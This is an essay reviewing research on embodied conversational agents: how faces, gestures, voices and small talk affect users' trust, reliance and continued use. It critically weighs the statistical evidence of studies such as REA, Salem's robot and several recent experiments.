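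The students also thought they were playing with a real woman in another room, and a person's smile can be useful evidence of how cooperative they are. The Max Planck Society's *Smiling builds trust* describes a study in which people whose smiles others rated as genuine were, on average, more cooperative. But a designer can make an agent's smile look authentic by changing three durations, regardless of what the agent does next. Krumhuber's experiments don't show whether users who know this would still trust the slower smile.

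### A face that reacts to a donation

In *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* (Takagi and Terada, 2021), people in Japan imagined unexpectedly receiving 1,000 yen and being able to give some of it to children orphaned by traffic accidents. They set the amount with a slider below an animated girl with large eyes. For some participants, her face changed from sad at zero to happy at 1,000 yen as they moved the slider, while for others it stayed neutral.

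The 98 people in the analysis gave an average of 456 yen when the face changed and 313 when it did not. The difference of 143 yen (95% interval roughly 25 to 260) corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5. Nobody gave real money, so the effect might be smaller in a real appeal.

The researchers also varied the girl's blinking. In one version she did not blink, and in the other she blinked about 24 times a minute when the donation was zero and three times a minute at the maximum, because earlier work had linked frequent blinking to negative emotions. Blinking made no significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as that of the expressions.

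The changing face did not significantly affect ratings of how human-like, alive, likeable, intelligent or safe the character seemed. People who thought she seemed more alive donated more, and Takagi and Terada suggest that this impression explains the donations. But it can't explain why the changing face raised more money, because that face did not significantly affect how alive she seemed.

A simpler explanation is that moving the slider showed people which amounts seemed to make her happy, and they may have wanted to please her or avoid making her sad. The changing face was also the only one that responded to the user. A bar that turned from red to green might have had the same effect. Comparing the face with such a bar would show whether the emotion mattered or only the feedback.

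### Apologising after a mistake

Regret was the most effective expression after Ethan had exploited a player, which suggests that a sad face might also help a machine recover from an error. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), using 30 students and a four-legged robot with a small screen for a face. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task, it succeeded once and looked glad. It then failed, looked sad, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

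| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Trust was 65.3 before the students worked with the robot. After the apology, they regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Their ratings of the robot as friendly and communicative recovered better than their ratings of its competence. This makes sense, because an apology can show goodwill but can't show that the robot is now able to do the task.

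It is unclear how much of the recovery in trust came from the face, because every student saw the sad face and heard the apology together. No group saw the robot fail without apologising, so trust might also have recovered on its own as the shock of the failure wore off, or because the researchers asked about it again.

After one failure, 90% of students were willing to give the robot another chance, but only 63% were after a second. The robot had apologised both times, so its apologies did not prevent this drop. The study can't show whether the first apology made the second failure worse, as a broken promise might, because it did not include a robot that failed twice without apologising.

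Some students who were pessimistic about robots said that on a busy construction site they would rather have the robot correct its mistake than apologize. Among the five most pessimistic, average trust fell further after the first apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the preference for a correction is reasonable. A partner's regret is useful to a player in the prisoner's dilemma because a partner who regrets defecting can choose differently next time, whereas a robot that apologizes for miscounting bricks may still be unable to count them correctly.

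Facial expressions may help people repair cooperation with each other. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), 172 students played at least 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Half saw a simple cartoon face that showed their partner's expression live. These students cooperated more, mainly after one of the pair had defected. Players' actions in the previous round still predicted their choices much better than their expressions did.

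The effect is probably less certain than the paper's *p*-value of below 0.001 suggests. The statistical model lists 86 players rather than 172, so it seems to have treated students from different groups as the same person. The partners were also real people, whose expressions, unlike Ethan's, could reveal something about their intentions.

### When expressions don't fit

De Melo and Terada tested whether an agent that shows emotion, whatever the emotion, earns more trust than one with a neutral face. In their study, 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some believed their partner was a person and others believed it was a machine, but everyone played against the same program.

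The partner's cooperative face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the player. Its competitive face showed joy after exploiting the player and regret after mutual cooperation. Both faces looked sad when both players defected, while a neutral face showed no emotion. People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the cooperative face, 38% with the neutral one and 29% with the competitive one.

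The researchers analysed partners whose faces were typical of the player's own country separately from those whose faces were typical of the other country. The cooperative face did not do significantly better than the neutral one in either half of the data. When the halves are combined, however, it has an advantage of about 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 13. The competitive face did about 9 points worse than the neutral one, so badly chosen expressions reduced cooperation about as much as well-chosen ones increased it.

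Other results suggest that showing more emotion is not always better. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) describes a cooperation game in which people trusted an emotional robot less than a neutral one and cooperated with it less. Unpleasant expressions can also be useful. In negotiation experiments cited by de Melo and colleagues, people made more concessions to an angry opponent because they inferred that the opponent had ambitious goals.

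An expression may also need to accompany a sensible reply. In *Impact Study of Nonverbal Facial Cues on Spontaneous Chatting with Virtual Humans* (Gobron, Ahn and colleagues, 2013), 40 people each chatted by text with a virtual bartender four times. A chatbot wrote his replies in two of the chats, and a hidden person wrote them in the other two. In one chat of each kind, his face showed subtle emotions that software had derived from the text.

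When a person wrote the replies, the expressions raised the average rating of emotional connection from 42% to 53% of the maximum. With the chatbot, the rating fell from 49% to 46%. Perhaps the expressions helped only when the conversation made sense. But the researchers did not report a test of whether the two effects differed, and chatbots have improved so much since 2013 that expressions may now help them too.

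### Users from different cultures

The same expression can also mean different things to different users. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) reports a comparison in which Japanese and American participants judged photographs of posed expressions. For one pose of anger, 82% of the Japanese participants but 34% of the Americans chose anger. For one pose of disgust, 66% of the Japanese participants and 18% of the Americans chose disgust. These are two striking examples from a set of Japanese faces, so they don't show how often such misunderstandings happen.

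De Melo and Terada, by contrast, found no significant difference between Japanese and American players in how they responded to the partner's emotions. The game may have made the expressions easier to interpret, because players knew what had just happened and how many points each side had won. The partner also mainly showed joy and regret rather than anger or disgust. In an open-ended conversation, users have much less information to help them work out why an agent looks displeased.

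According to the Maricopa Community Colleges' *cultural display rules*, people in the United States tend to judge emotions from the mouth, and people in Japan from the eyes. Krumhuber's authentic-looking smile, which moved only the mouth, won the trust of nearly all the students who saw it in Wales, but it might be less convincing in Japan.

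## Gesture, and cues that contradict each other

People rely on the situation to interpret a facial expression and on speech to interpret most gestures. Two hands held apart could show the width of a shelf or the length of a fish, and the listener needs the speaker's words to know which. The table lists the main types of gesture, as described in *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell) and *Examining the Use of Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Agents* (Wang and Ruiz).

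| Gesture | Example | What it gives the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing (deictic) | A finger towards a cupboard, with "that one" | Which object or place the speaker means |
| Depicting a thing or action (iconic) | Hands that trace the three sides of a porch | Shape, size, position or movement, which the words may leave out |
| Depicting an idea (metaphoric) | A sweep of the hand, with "the property title is free and clear" | An image of something that has no physical form |
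| Beating time (beat) | A small flick of the hand on one word | Which part of the sentence is new |
| Emblem | A thumbs-up | A complete message that can replace words |

Most of these gestures help only if they match the speech in meaning and timing. Suppose a clinic's video agent offers a patient "Friday at two". A beat gesture on "Friday" marks the day as the new information, which is right if she has just asked which day is free. If the same gesture comes half a second late, it falls on "two" and suggests that the time has changed. If the agent points to Thursday on a calendar while saying "Friday", she must decide which day it means.

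### Generated gestures

Software that learns gestures from recordings is better at making movement look human than at matching it to speech, so researchers measure the two separately. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023), a public comparison of gesture generators, asked people whether the motion looked human, whether it suited the agent's speech, and whether it suited the behaviour of the agent's conversation partner. *Reality Check* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many systems in such tests move very naturally, but raters are often close to chance at telling whether the gestures belong to the speech.

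Du and colleagues then ran a test of their own. They showed 180 people 20-second clips of a talking figure with three kinds of movement:

- **Matched.** The movements that the speaker had made while saying those words.
- **Mismatched.** Movements that the same speaker had made while saying something else.
- **Generated.** Movements that one of three recent systems had produced from the speech.

People rated the matched movements as fitting the speech far better than the generated or mismatched ones (*d* between about 1.2 and 2.5, depending on how the figure looked). Although the generators had processed the speech, their movements were not rated significantly better than the mismatched ones, which came from a different passage. Everyone saw all three kinds, so the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small difference.

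People also rated the gestures as more helpful for understanding when the movements were matched. That rating came from a single question, and the experiment didn't test what people had understood. It also used only three clips and averaged the results across the three generators, which could hide one good system. Du and colleagues note that a 2025 model trained on a large collection of two-person conversations produced gestures that fit the speech about as well as recorded human motion does.

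The mismatched movements were wrong in both meaning and timing, so the ratings can't show which fault people minded. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) describes a procedure that could separate the two. People first watch the motion without sound and rate how human it looks, then watch it with sound and give separate ratings for its timing and its match to the content.

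Newer systems are improving on older ones. *RoboGesture* (2026) generates gestures for humanoid robots in real time, and people who compared pairs of clips preferred the rhythm and meaning of its gestures to those of every earlier system tested. But this is only a small achievement if the earlier systems' gestures are no better than mismatched movement.

### Learned gestures in live use

People usually judge generated gestures from video clips. *Evaluating Data-Driven Co-Speech Gestures of Embodied Conversational Agents through Real-Time Interaction* (He, Pereira and Kucherenko, 2022) instead tested them with 28 people who used an agent. Each person chose Roman monuments by voice command, and a virtual robot standing beside a picture described each one for about 40 seconds. In one version the robot made gestures that a model had learned from recordings, and in the other its hands hung at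 its sides, though it still breathed and shifted slightly.

Ratings of likeability, liveliness, intelligence and human-likeness did not differ significantly between the gesturing robot and the still one, nor did people's reports of their own focus. A sample of this size would often miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. In interviews afterwards, 13 people preferred the gesturing robot, nine preferred the still one, and six liked neither or could not decide. Some found the gestures vivid and friendly. Others found them distracting, and one complained that the robot gestured constantly, whereas people gesture only at certain moments. Another said the movements looked random because the robot never pointed at or depicted anything.

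Eye tracking showed a difference that did not appear in the questionnaire. People looked at the gesturing robot 25% of the time and at the still one 20%. They looked at the picture somewhat less when the robot gestured (48% against 53%), although that difference could be due to chance. Extra attention to the agent isn't always a benefit, because a guide who waves constantly may draw visitors' eyes away from the monument. He et al. make the same point about a virtual maths teacher, whose students should be looking at the slides.

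The study was also less interactive than its title suggests. The researchers had generated the speech and gestures in advance, and users did little more than choose the next topic. The study therefore can't show how people would respond to gestures in a conversation to which they contributed more.

### A robot that points the wrong way

He and colleagues contrast their result with that of Maha Salem and her colleagues, who reported in 2013 that people liked a robot more if it gestured. Salem's team asked 62 people at Bielefeld University in Germany to unpack nine kitchen items with help from a Honda humanoid robot with no moving facial features. The robot used the same words to tell everyone where each item went. For some people it stood still. For others it made 21 gestures that matched its words, such as pointing up while saying "put it up there". For the rest, 11 of the 21 gestures were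 wrong, so it might say "up" and point down.

| Average result | No gestures | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of closeness to the robot | 3.23 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Wish to live with the robot | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items put in the wrong place or left on the table | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

People who saw mismatched gestures rated the robot highest but made the most mistakes, about one per person compared with one for every four people in the other groups. The spoken instructions were sufficient on their own, so the wrong gestures must have misled people. Matching gestures did not reduce errors, probably because there were hardly any to prevent.

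The evidence that people prefer a robot that contradicts itself is weak. The mismatched robot was rated significantly above the motionless one on all the measures of how people saw it, but its advantage over the robot with matching gestures was marginally significant on only one of them, the wish to live with it. The comparison with the motionless robot also cannot separate the effect of gesture from that of movement in general, because that robot did not even turn its head. The safer conclusion is that people liked a moving robot more than a still one, and that some wrong gestures did not remove this preference during five minutes in which mistakes had no consequences. People might be less tolerant of wrong gestures when taking instructions about medicines.

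Several people in the mismatged group told the experimenter that the robot was "cheeky" or was trying to fool them. They treated the contradiction as deliberate. People do this with each other too, since someone who says "wonderful" in a bored way is usually being sarcastic.

### Contradictions that carry meaning

In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) sort contradictions between words and body language by their effect. A speaker can strengthen a message through irony, as with a bored "wonderful", or soften it, as when criticising someone's work with a warm smile. A speaker can also reveal a feeling without wanting to, as when a patient says she is fine but her body shows distress. A virtual patient gives trainee counsellors something to practise on only if her body can contradict her words in this way.

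Most systems choose an agent's movements from the sentence alone, so they miss cases where the body should contradict the words. When Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella gave a language model only the sentence "This was a complete disaster", it selected a furrowed brow, a slow shake of the head and slumped shoulders. Those movements would be wrong for friends laughing about a failed dinner party. When the prompt included the social situation, the model selected the intended contradictions without being told which kind to use. Observers read the agent's attitude and emotions differently than when its body matched its words, and the difference was in the direction the researchers intended.

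Whether a contradiction between cues works depends on whether the user can find a reason for it. A smile during criticism has an obvious reason, but when a robot points down while saying "up", the reason isn't obvious, so people either make a mistake or invent an explanation, such as that the robot is teasing them.

### REA and the trouble with small talk

An agent can also contradict itself if its words suggest one kind of personality and its body another, even when no single gesture is wrong. REA, the virtual estate agent whose small talk people enjoyed by telephone but not on screen, seems to have done this by accident. Bickmore and Cassell had 58 people play someone looking for a flat in Boston. REA interviewed them about what they wanted and showed them two flats. The first had twice as many bedrooms as they had asked for and cost twice their budget. The second had the right number of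 bedrooms and was 50% over budget, but the price was negotiable.

People who used the telephone saw only the flats, while the others also saw a life-sized REA. In the chatty version, REA complained about the microphone and apologised for her voice. Before asking what people could afford, she remarked that Boston was more expensive than it used to be. A hidden operator ran REA from a script, so faulty speech recognition did not affect the results.

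Small talk made REA seem more fun, less tedious and more understanding by telephone, but had the opposite effects on screen. Bickmore and Cassell had expected it to help most when people could see her. People who used the telephone also liked REA more overall and found her warmer and friendlier.

The researchers blamed REA's limited body language. She smiled only to manage conversational turns, and had none of the behaviour that people use to show liking, such as leaning forward or smiling often. She also looked away before long sentences, partly to cover the delay while the system prepared them. People who look away a lot can seem shy. One user who met the chatty REA found it unnatural when she looked to the side and back before speaking. A reserved manner suits questions about bedrooms but is odd alongside small talk about the weather.

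The dislike may also have arisen because REA could not deal with users who took the initiative, and often interrupted them. These users found the telephone version less tedious, while more passive users found it more tedious. On screen, the active users may have taken REA's pauses as an invitation to speak when she was about to continue.

### Personality and trust

In an earlier experiment, small talk made extroverts trust REA more but made no significant difference to introverts. In the new experiment, a similar pattern appeared only when people could see her, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. Most of the effect came from the face-to-face version without small talk, where introverts trusted her more than they did in the other versions and extroverts trusted her less.

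This led Bickmore and Cassell to reinterpret the earlier finding. They had thought that small talk built trust, but now suggested that people trusted an agent who resembled them. The businesslike REA on screen seemed introverted in both her words and her body, which appealed to introverts and put extroverts off. Trust stayed near the average when she made small talk on screen, because her words and body conflicted, and in telephone conversations, because there was no body to judge.

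The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Dividing 58 people by version and personality leaves about seven in each group. The researchers also inferred REA's introversion after seeing the results, based on her behaviour and users' comments. Trust also did not explain how much people would pay for the second flat. Extroverts tended to offer more when they could see REA and introverts when they could not, but this could be chance.

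Other studies support the idea that a body conveys personality. Wang and Ruiz describe an experiment by Neff and colleagues in which people rated an agent as more introverted if it kept its arms close to its body, and as more extroverted if it gestured more often. Bee, Pollock and colleagues found that an agent's gaze and the disagreeableness of its wording each affected how dominant it seemed. A designer who softens the wording but leaves the agent staring at the user has therefore changed only part of what creates that impression.

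### Judging the whole pattern

Small talk helped REA in one medium, screen or telephone, and hurt it in the other, so the value of a cue is not fixed. Users seem to judge cues in combination and find it hard to judge one separately. When Du and colleagues told people to ignore the speech and rate how human the movement looked, they still gave lower ratings to real human movement that did not fit the words. In He's study, 17 of the 28 people thought that the two robots had different voices, although both used the same speech synthesiser.

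An agent's face can affect how people judge its gestures. In another of Du's experiments, 131 people watched the same gestures on figures with different faces. They thought the gestures fitted the speech better when the face blinked and moved its lips than when it was frozen. The frozen face also made the figure seem less human than a blurred or covered face did. A still face that would be harmless in a portrait can therefore be a disadvantage for an agent whose body moves.

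Realistic detail can have a similar drawback. People found a photorealistic figure harder to understand than a plain mannequin when its gestures were generated or mismatched.

Pairing a human-sounding voice with a machine-like face is a good test of whether all of an agent's cues should be equally human-like. If cues must match in realism, a robotic voice should suit that face better. Under the rival maximisation hypothesis, every channel should be as good as possible, so users should prefer the human voice even if the face is less human-like.

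*Synthetically Expressive* (Du, Keegan and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies on ordinary screens mostly favour the human voice. In the work it reviews, people disliked the pairing of a synthetic voice with robotic movement and saw it as the worst match of all, although both were equally artificial. People seem to be more sensitive to inconsistency in virtual reality, where synthetic voices have seemed less compatible with a character's appearance and have reduced social presence.

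In one experiment, 219 people watched a human-looking character deliver one-minute monologues in VR or on a screen. The character had a recorded or synthetic voice and recorded or generated gestures. VR made the recorded voice and recorded gestures seem better matched, but not the synthetic combinations. Having just one of the two recorded was enough to produce emotional and empathic responses similar to those produced when both were. With about 27 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in these responses.

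The researchers had also edited the synthetic speech so that its pauses lined up with the recorded gestures. This made the mixed characters well timed, though uneven in realism. By contrast, the words and bodies of REA and Salem's robot were about equally artificial but conveyed different things. People seem to tolerate uneven realism better than conflicting messages, at least on a screen. A human-sounding voice is therefore probably the better choice for a cartoon robot, provided that its mouth moves with the words and its manner suits what it says. A photorealistic face with a synthetic voice is riskier, because it can make people like the character less and may contribute to the eeriness of almost-human figures.

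## From trust to reliance and continued use

A clinic that gives its agent a face wants patients to follow the agent's advice, and a company that sells an AI tutor wants students to keep using it. Designers often assume that social cues increase social presence, that presence increases trust, that trust increases reliance, and that reliance leads to continued use.

A chain like this is weaker than any of its links. If a cue affects use only through the steps in between, and the effects are linear, the total effect is the product of the effects at each step. With a correlation of 0.5 at all four steps, which is large by convention, the correlation between cue and use would be

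$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.06$$

That is less than a small effect. The first link is also weaker than 0.5, since Xu and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.17 between human-like cues and social presence. A face could still have a larger effect on use in another way, such as by making the conversation more enjoyable.

### Does presence lead to trust?

Users may find an agent human-like for one reason and trust it for another. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people chat by text with versions of the language model Gemini that differed in warmth and competence. Going from the coldest version to the warmest raised human-likeness ratings by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, but trust by only 0.6. Going from the least competent version to the most competent raised trust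 by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on human-likeness.

Human-likeness isn't quite the same as social presence. The least competent version was also deliberately poor, so competence would matter less in a choice between two good products. Even so, making an agent seem more human looks like an inefficient way to make people trust it.

A human face can raise trust ratings, at least at first sight. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed people still images of a medical chatbot with a real human face, a cartoon face or an abstract icon, and with either empathic or plain replies. More human-like pictures and empathic replies both increased trust and the intention to use the chatbot, and the two cues reinforced each other. The cues also affected some measures of where people looked, but the study detected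 no joint effect on those measures.

In another experiment, a face attracted attention without raising trust. Robb, Lopes and colleagues (*Seeing eye to eye*, 2023) asked 31 people, nearly all students, to manage a simulated fire on an offshore energy platform. An assistant reported what was happening and asked which robots to send. In one round, the assistant was a robotic head with a projected face, which looked at the user or the screen and briefly showed fear, sadness, frustration or happiness. In the other, it was a smart speaker with the same voice. A hidden operator chose the assistant's replies in both rounds.

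In the first phase of the task, people looked at the head for a median of 7.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the speaker. They also answered the head's requests for decisions faster, in a median of 4.4 seconds compared with 5.0 for the speaker's. But their trust ratings were almost identical, at 83.6 out of 100 for the head and 83.0 for the speaker. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.4 to 3.5 points, narrow enough to rule out a medium-sized effect on this scale.

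Afterwards, Robb and colleagues asked which assistant people would trust more in an emergency. This time 17 chose the head, seven the speaker and seven neither. The researchers report a significant preference for the head, but they tested whether the three answers were equally common. Without the seven who chose neither, the split of 17 to seven just misses significance (*p* = 0.06). People may also answer differently when they compare two assistants than when they rate each one after using it, so a company that asks customers which version they trust more may find a preference for the face that would not appear in ordinary ratings.

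The quicker decisions do not show reliance, because the assistant supplied facts and asked for decisions, so people could answer quickly without following any advice. People were no more likely to put out the fire in time with the head than with the speaker, although success depended largely on which robots they happened to choose.

### Does trust lead to reliance?

Trust and reliance usually go together, but a trust score can't show what a user will do. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who trusted an AI assistant more were also more likely to follow it. This doesn't mean that a cue that makes an assistant friendlier will increase reliance.

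The researchers asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood-defence project in a fictional city. The participants then chatted by text with an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Some used a warm version with friendly greetings, praise and emojis, and some used a version that explained its points in terms of their job or hobbies.

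In every version, most of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how many did so, and neither worked indirectly by raising trust. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive, as measured by changes in people's confidence in the experts. People who said they knew more about AI relied on the assistant more, even though they rated its competence lower.

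Other experiments have also found that people's trust does not always match their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people judged AI advisers to be more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their decisions about how much to donate to charity did not differ whether they received AI advice, human advice or none. According to research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026), changing the task can change how much people rely on an AI without changing how much they say they trust it. Making users think harder before they accept an answer can also reduce overreliance, even though users like such systems less. A designer who keeps the version users rate highest may therefore discard the one that leads to better decisions.

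There is little direct evidence on whether a human-like appearance changes reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared panels of ordinary AI advisers with panels of human-like ones. The human-like appearance made no significant difference to reliance in any of the tasks, although it made the advice seem more useful in one about dating.

### Is the reliance deserved?

Even if a face did increase reliance, that would be good for users only if the agent was reliable enough at the task to deserve it. Neither a trust score nor a count of how often users follow the agent's advice measures that reliability. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites reviews that warn against treating people's dependence on a system as evidence that it is trustworthy.

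Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that users accept 70% of its advice when it has no face and 85% when it has one, whether the advice is right or wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 pieces of advice.

| | Without a face | With a face | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 490 | 595 | +105 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 210 | 255 | +45 |
| Right advice rejected | 210 | 105 | −105 |
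| Wrong advice rejected | 90 | 45 | −45 |

The face leads users to accept correct advice 105 more times and wrong advice 45 more times. If each decision has only two options, users who reject wrong advice choose correctly, and the total number of right decisions rises from 580 to 640.

Users therefore do better on average, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. With or without the face, 70% of the advice they accept is right. They gain only because the agent is right more often than it is wrong. If an agent were right 40% of the time, the same increase in acceptance would add 60 good decisions and 90 bad ones. In general, if the agent is right with probability *p* and the face raises acceptance by Δ, then out of *N* pieces of advice

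$$\text{added good} = N p \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{added bad} = N(1-p)\Delta$$

In the first case, the face does more harm than good if the harm from following a piece of wrong advice is more than about 2.3 times the benefit from following a piece of right advice (105 divided by 45). That could easily be true of advice about medicines.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same pattern in a real experiment with a more informative interface instead of a face. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. When the interface broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations, people followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but also wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%). They responded correctly in 66.9% of trials, up from 61.8%, but would have reached 75% by always following the advice. The researchers concluded that the richer interface had not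 helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

To rely on an agent appropriately, users need to find out when it has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss puzzles with a language model by text. Each puzzle had two possible answers and covered a subject such as physics or probability. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded them in a fifth conversation.

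When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the model with a good record persuaded them 38% of the time and the one with a bad record 48%, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. The puzzles were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so participants had little chance of spotting errors on their own.

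An agent's face can't supply the missing feedback, because the agent can nod and smile just as warmly when its advice is wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. When users can't check an agent's advice themselves, a record of its past accuracy would probably help them more than a friendlier manner.

### Text, voice and avatar versions

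An ideal test of the whole chain would give people the same language model as text, a voice and a talking face. The model would be wrong at a known rate, and researchers would count how often people followed its right and wrong advice. Recent experiments have compared the three formats, but they have mostly collected users' ratings.

In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk for several minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older. It used the language model Claude 4 and drew on their answers to questions about their life and hopes. One group talked with it by text, a second heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third heard the cloned voice and saw an animated, artificially aged version of their face. A fourth group instead talked to a neutral voice with no personal story.

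Ratings of trust, persuasiveness and engagement did not differ significantly between the groups. All three personal versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the neutral voice did, with no significant differences among the three. People rated the text version as slightly more realistic than the animated face (5.7 against 5.4), but this difference could be due to chance.

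With 23 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two formats only if *d* was about 0.85, so a useful advantage for the face could have gone undetected. The text and voice versions also showed a still portrait of the older self, so the comparison tested what animation and a voice add to a portrait rather than the effect of showing a face.

The format seemed to affect what people talked about. With text, 53% of messages were about careers and business, and 19% were reflections on life and the future. With the animated face, such reflections made up 31% of messages. Ratings of the agent alone would not have shown this difference.

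In two smaller comparisons, people preferred a voice without a body. *Botson* (2026) compared a low-cost robot that used the language model GPT-4o with a voice-only agent that used the same model. People rated the voice-only agent as more helpful (4.33 against 2.83), but on average they trusted neither more than the other to give correct answers. The voice-only agent also sounded more natural, so the robot's body may not explain its lower rating. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), voice-only agents scored slightly higher than virtual humans for trust (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). No significance test is reported for these averages, so they are weak evidence that a face does harm.

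The best evidence that a talking figure can change behaviour comes from a larger experiment, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to one of six groups. Four groups talked about sustainability with an animated figure: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth used a text chatbot with a similarly ordinary persona, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after this stage, participants chose between products with more and less packaging in four categories, such as soap and snacks.

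The text chatbot made no difference compared with having no conversation. All four figures did better than the chatbot and did not differ significantly from each other. The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot because she had no famous identity or special strategy. People who talked to her chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than people who used the chatbot (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67).

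This is a meaningful effect on a choice, but the face may not have caused it. People spoke to the figures and typed to the chatbot, so the voice or the act of speaking could explain the difference. The products were also only pictures, and nobody bought anything. None of the conversations significantly changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause or how willing they were to share climate information.

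Trust does not explain the result well, either. The Thunberg figure had the largest effect on choices compared with the chatbot, but almost none of that effect was associated with how credible she seemed. The whale was the only figure for which credibility accounted for part of the effect, about a quarter. If a talking figure can change what people choose without first seeming more credible, the designers' chain leaves out at least one important route.

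### Attitudes and behaviour in customer research

Research on customers gives a broader view of the gap between attitudes and behaviour. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies that compared robots, chatbots or algorithms with human employees. In the table, a negative correlation means customers responded less favourably to the machine. The intervals are approximate.

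| Customers' response | *r* | 95% interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth of the agent | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.13 | 66 |
| Perceived competence of the agent | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.06 | 88 |
| Attitudes to the agent, such as rapport | −0.19 | −0.26 to −0.13 | 154 |
| Attitudes to the firm, such as satisfaction | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.04 | 272 |
| Intentions towards the agent | −0.22 | −0.29 to −0.14 | 42 |
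| Intentions towards the firm | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 | 169 |
| Behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.07 | 51 |
| Behaviour towards the firm, such as buying | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | 24 |

Customers thought less of machines than of human staff and were less inclined to use them, but their actual choices and purchases hardly differed between the two. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that managers need not worry much about customers' scepticism.

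That conclusion goes further than the evidence for conversational agents. Only 92 of the 943 results concern behaviour (the table leaves out 17 on customers' own performance, such as their accuracy at a task). Sixty-eight of these come from algorithms that make recommendations or decisions without a conversation, 16 from robots and just eight from chatbots. A customer who accepts a good recommendation from an algorithm may still reject an agent whose talking face makes them uncomfortable.

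The meta-analysis also compares machines with people, so it can't directly show what adding a face does. Looking more human was associated with a smaller disadvantage relative to human staff for robots, but a larger one for chatbots. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, and most of the underlying results concern attitudes. Still, they give some reason not to assume that what works for a robot will also work for a face on a screen.

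### What makes people accept an agent

Researchers use acceptance models to predict whether people will use a technology. The best known is the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. According to this model, people intend to use a system if they think it is useful and easy to use. Davis designed it for office software, and it does not include whether people enjoy a system's company.

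The Almere model, which Marcel Heerink and colleagues published in 2010, extends this approach to robots and screen agents for older people. It keeps usefulness and ease of use and adds social and emotional influences, including enjoyment, trust, anxiety about the technology and the opinions of family and friends. Social presence matters in this model mainly because it makes an agent more enjoyable. So an older man might chat with an agent every morning because he likes its company, without relying on it for anything.

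An agent can be enjoyable without being useful. If a man wants to know when to take his tablets, a pleasant face won't make up for a confusing answer. The model also relies heavily on what people say about a system, and people who like an agent may rate it as useful, easy to use and enjoyable because they like it. A strong correlation between enjoyment and intention to use an agent therefore doesn't prove that making it more enjoyable will make people use it more.

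Experiments on health chatbots suggest that social skills may improve users' ratings of a chatbot without doing much to increase its use. Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, pooled 25 studies of chatbots with skills such as empathy, humour and small talk. These skills improved users' ratings (*g* = 0.45), but their effect on use, which included intentions as well as behaviour, was small and not significant (*g* = 0.11, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.26). The analysis excluded agents with a face or body, so similar research on embodied agents is needed to show whether their social cues have the same limited effect.

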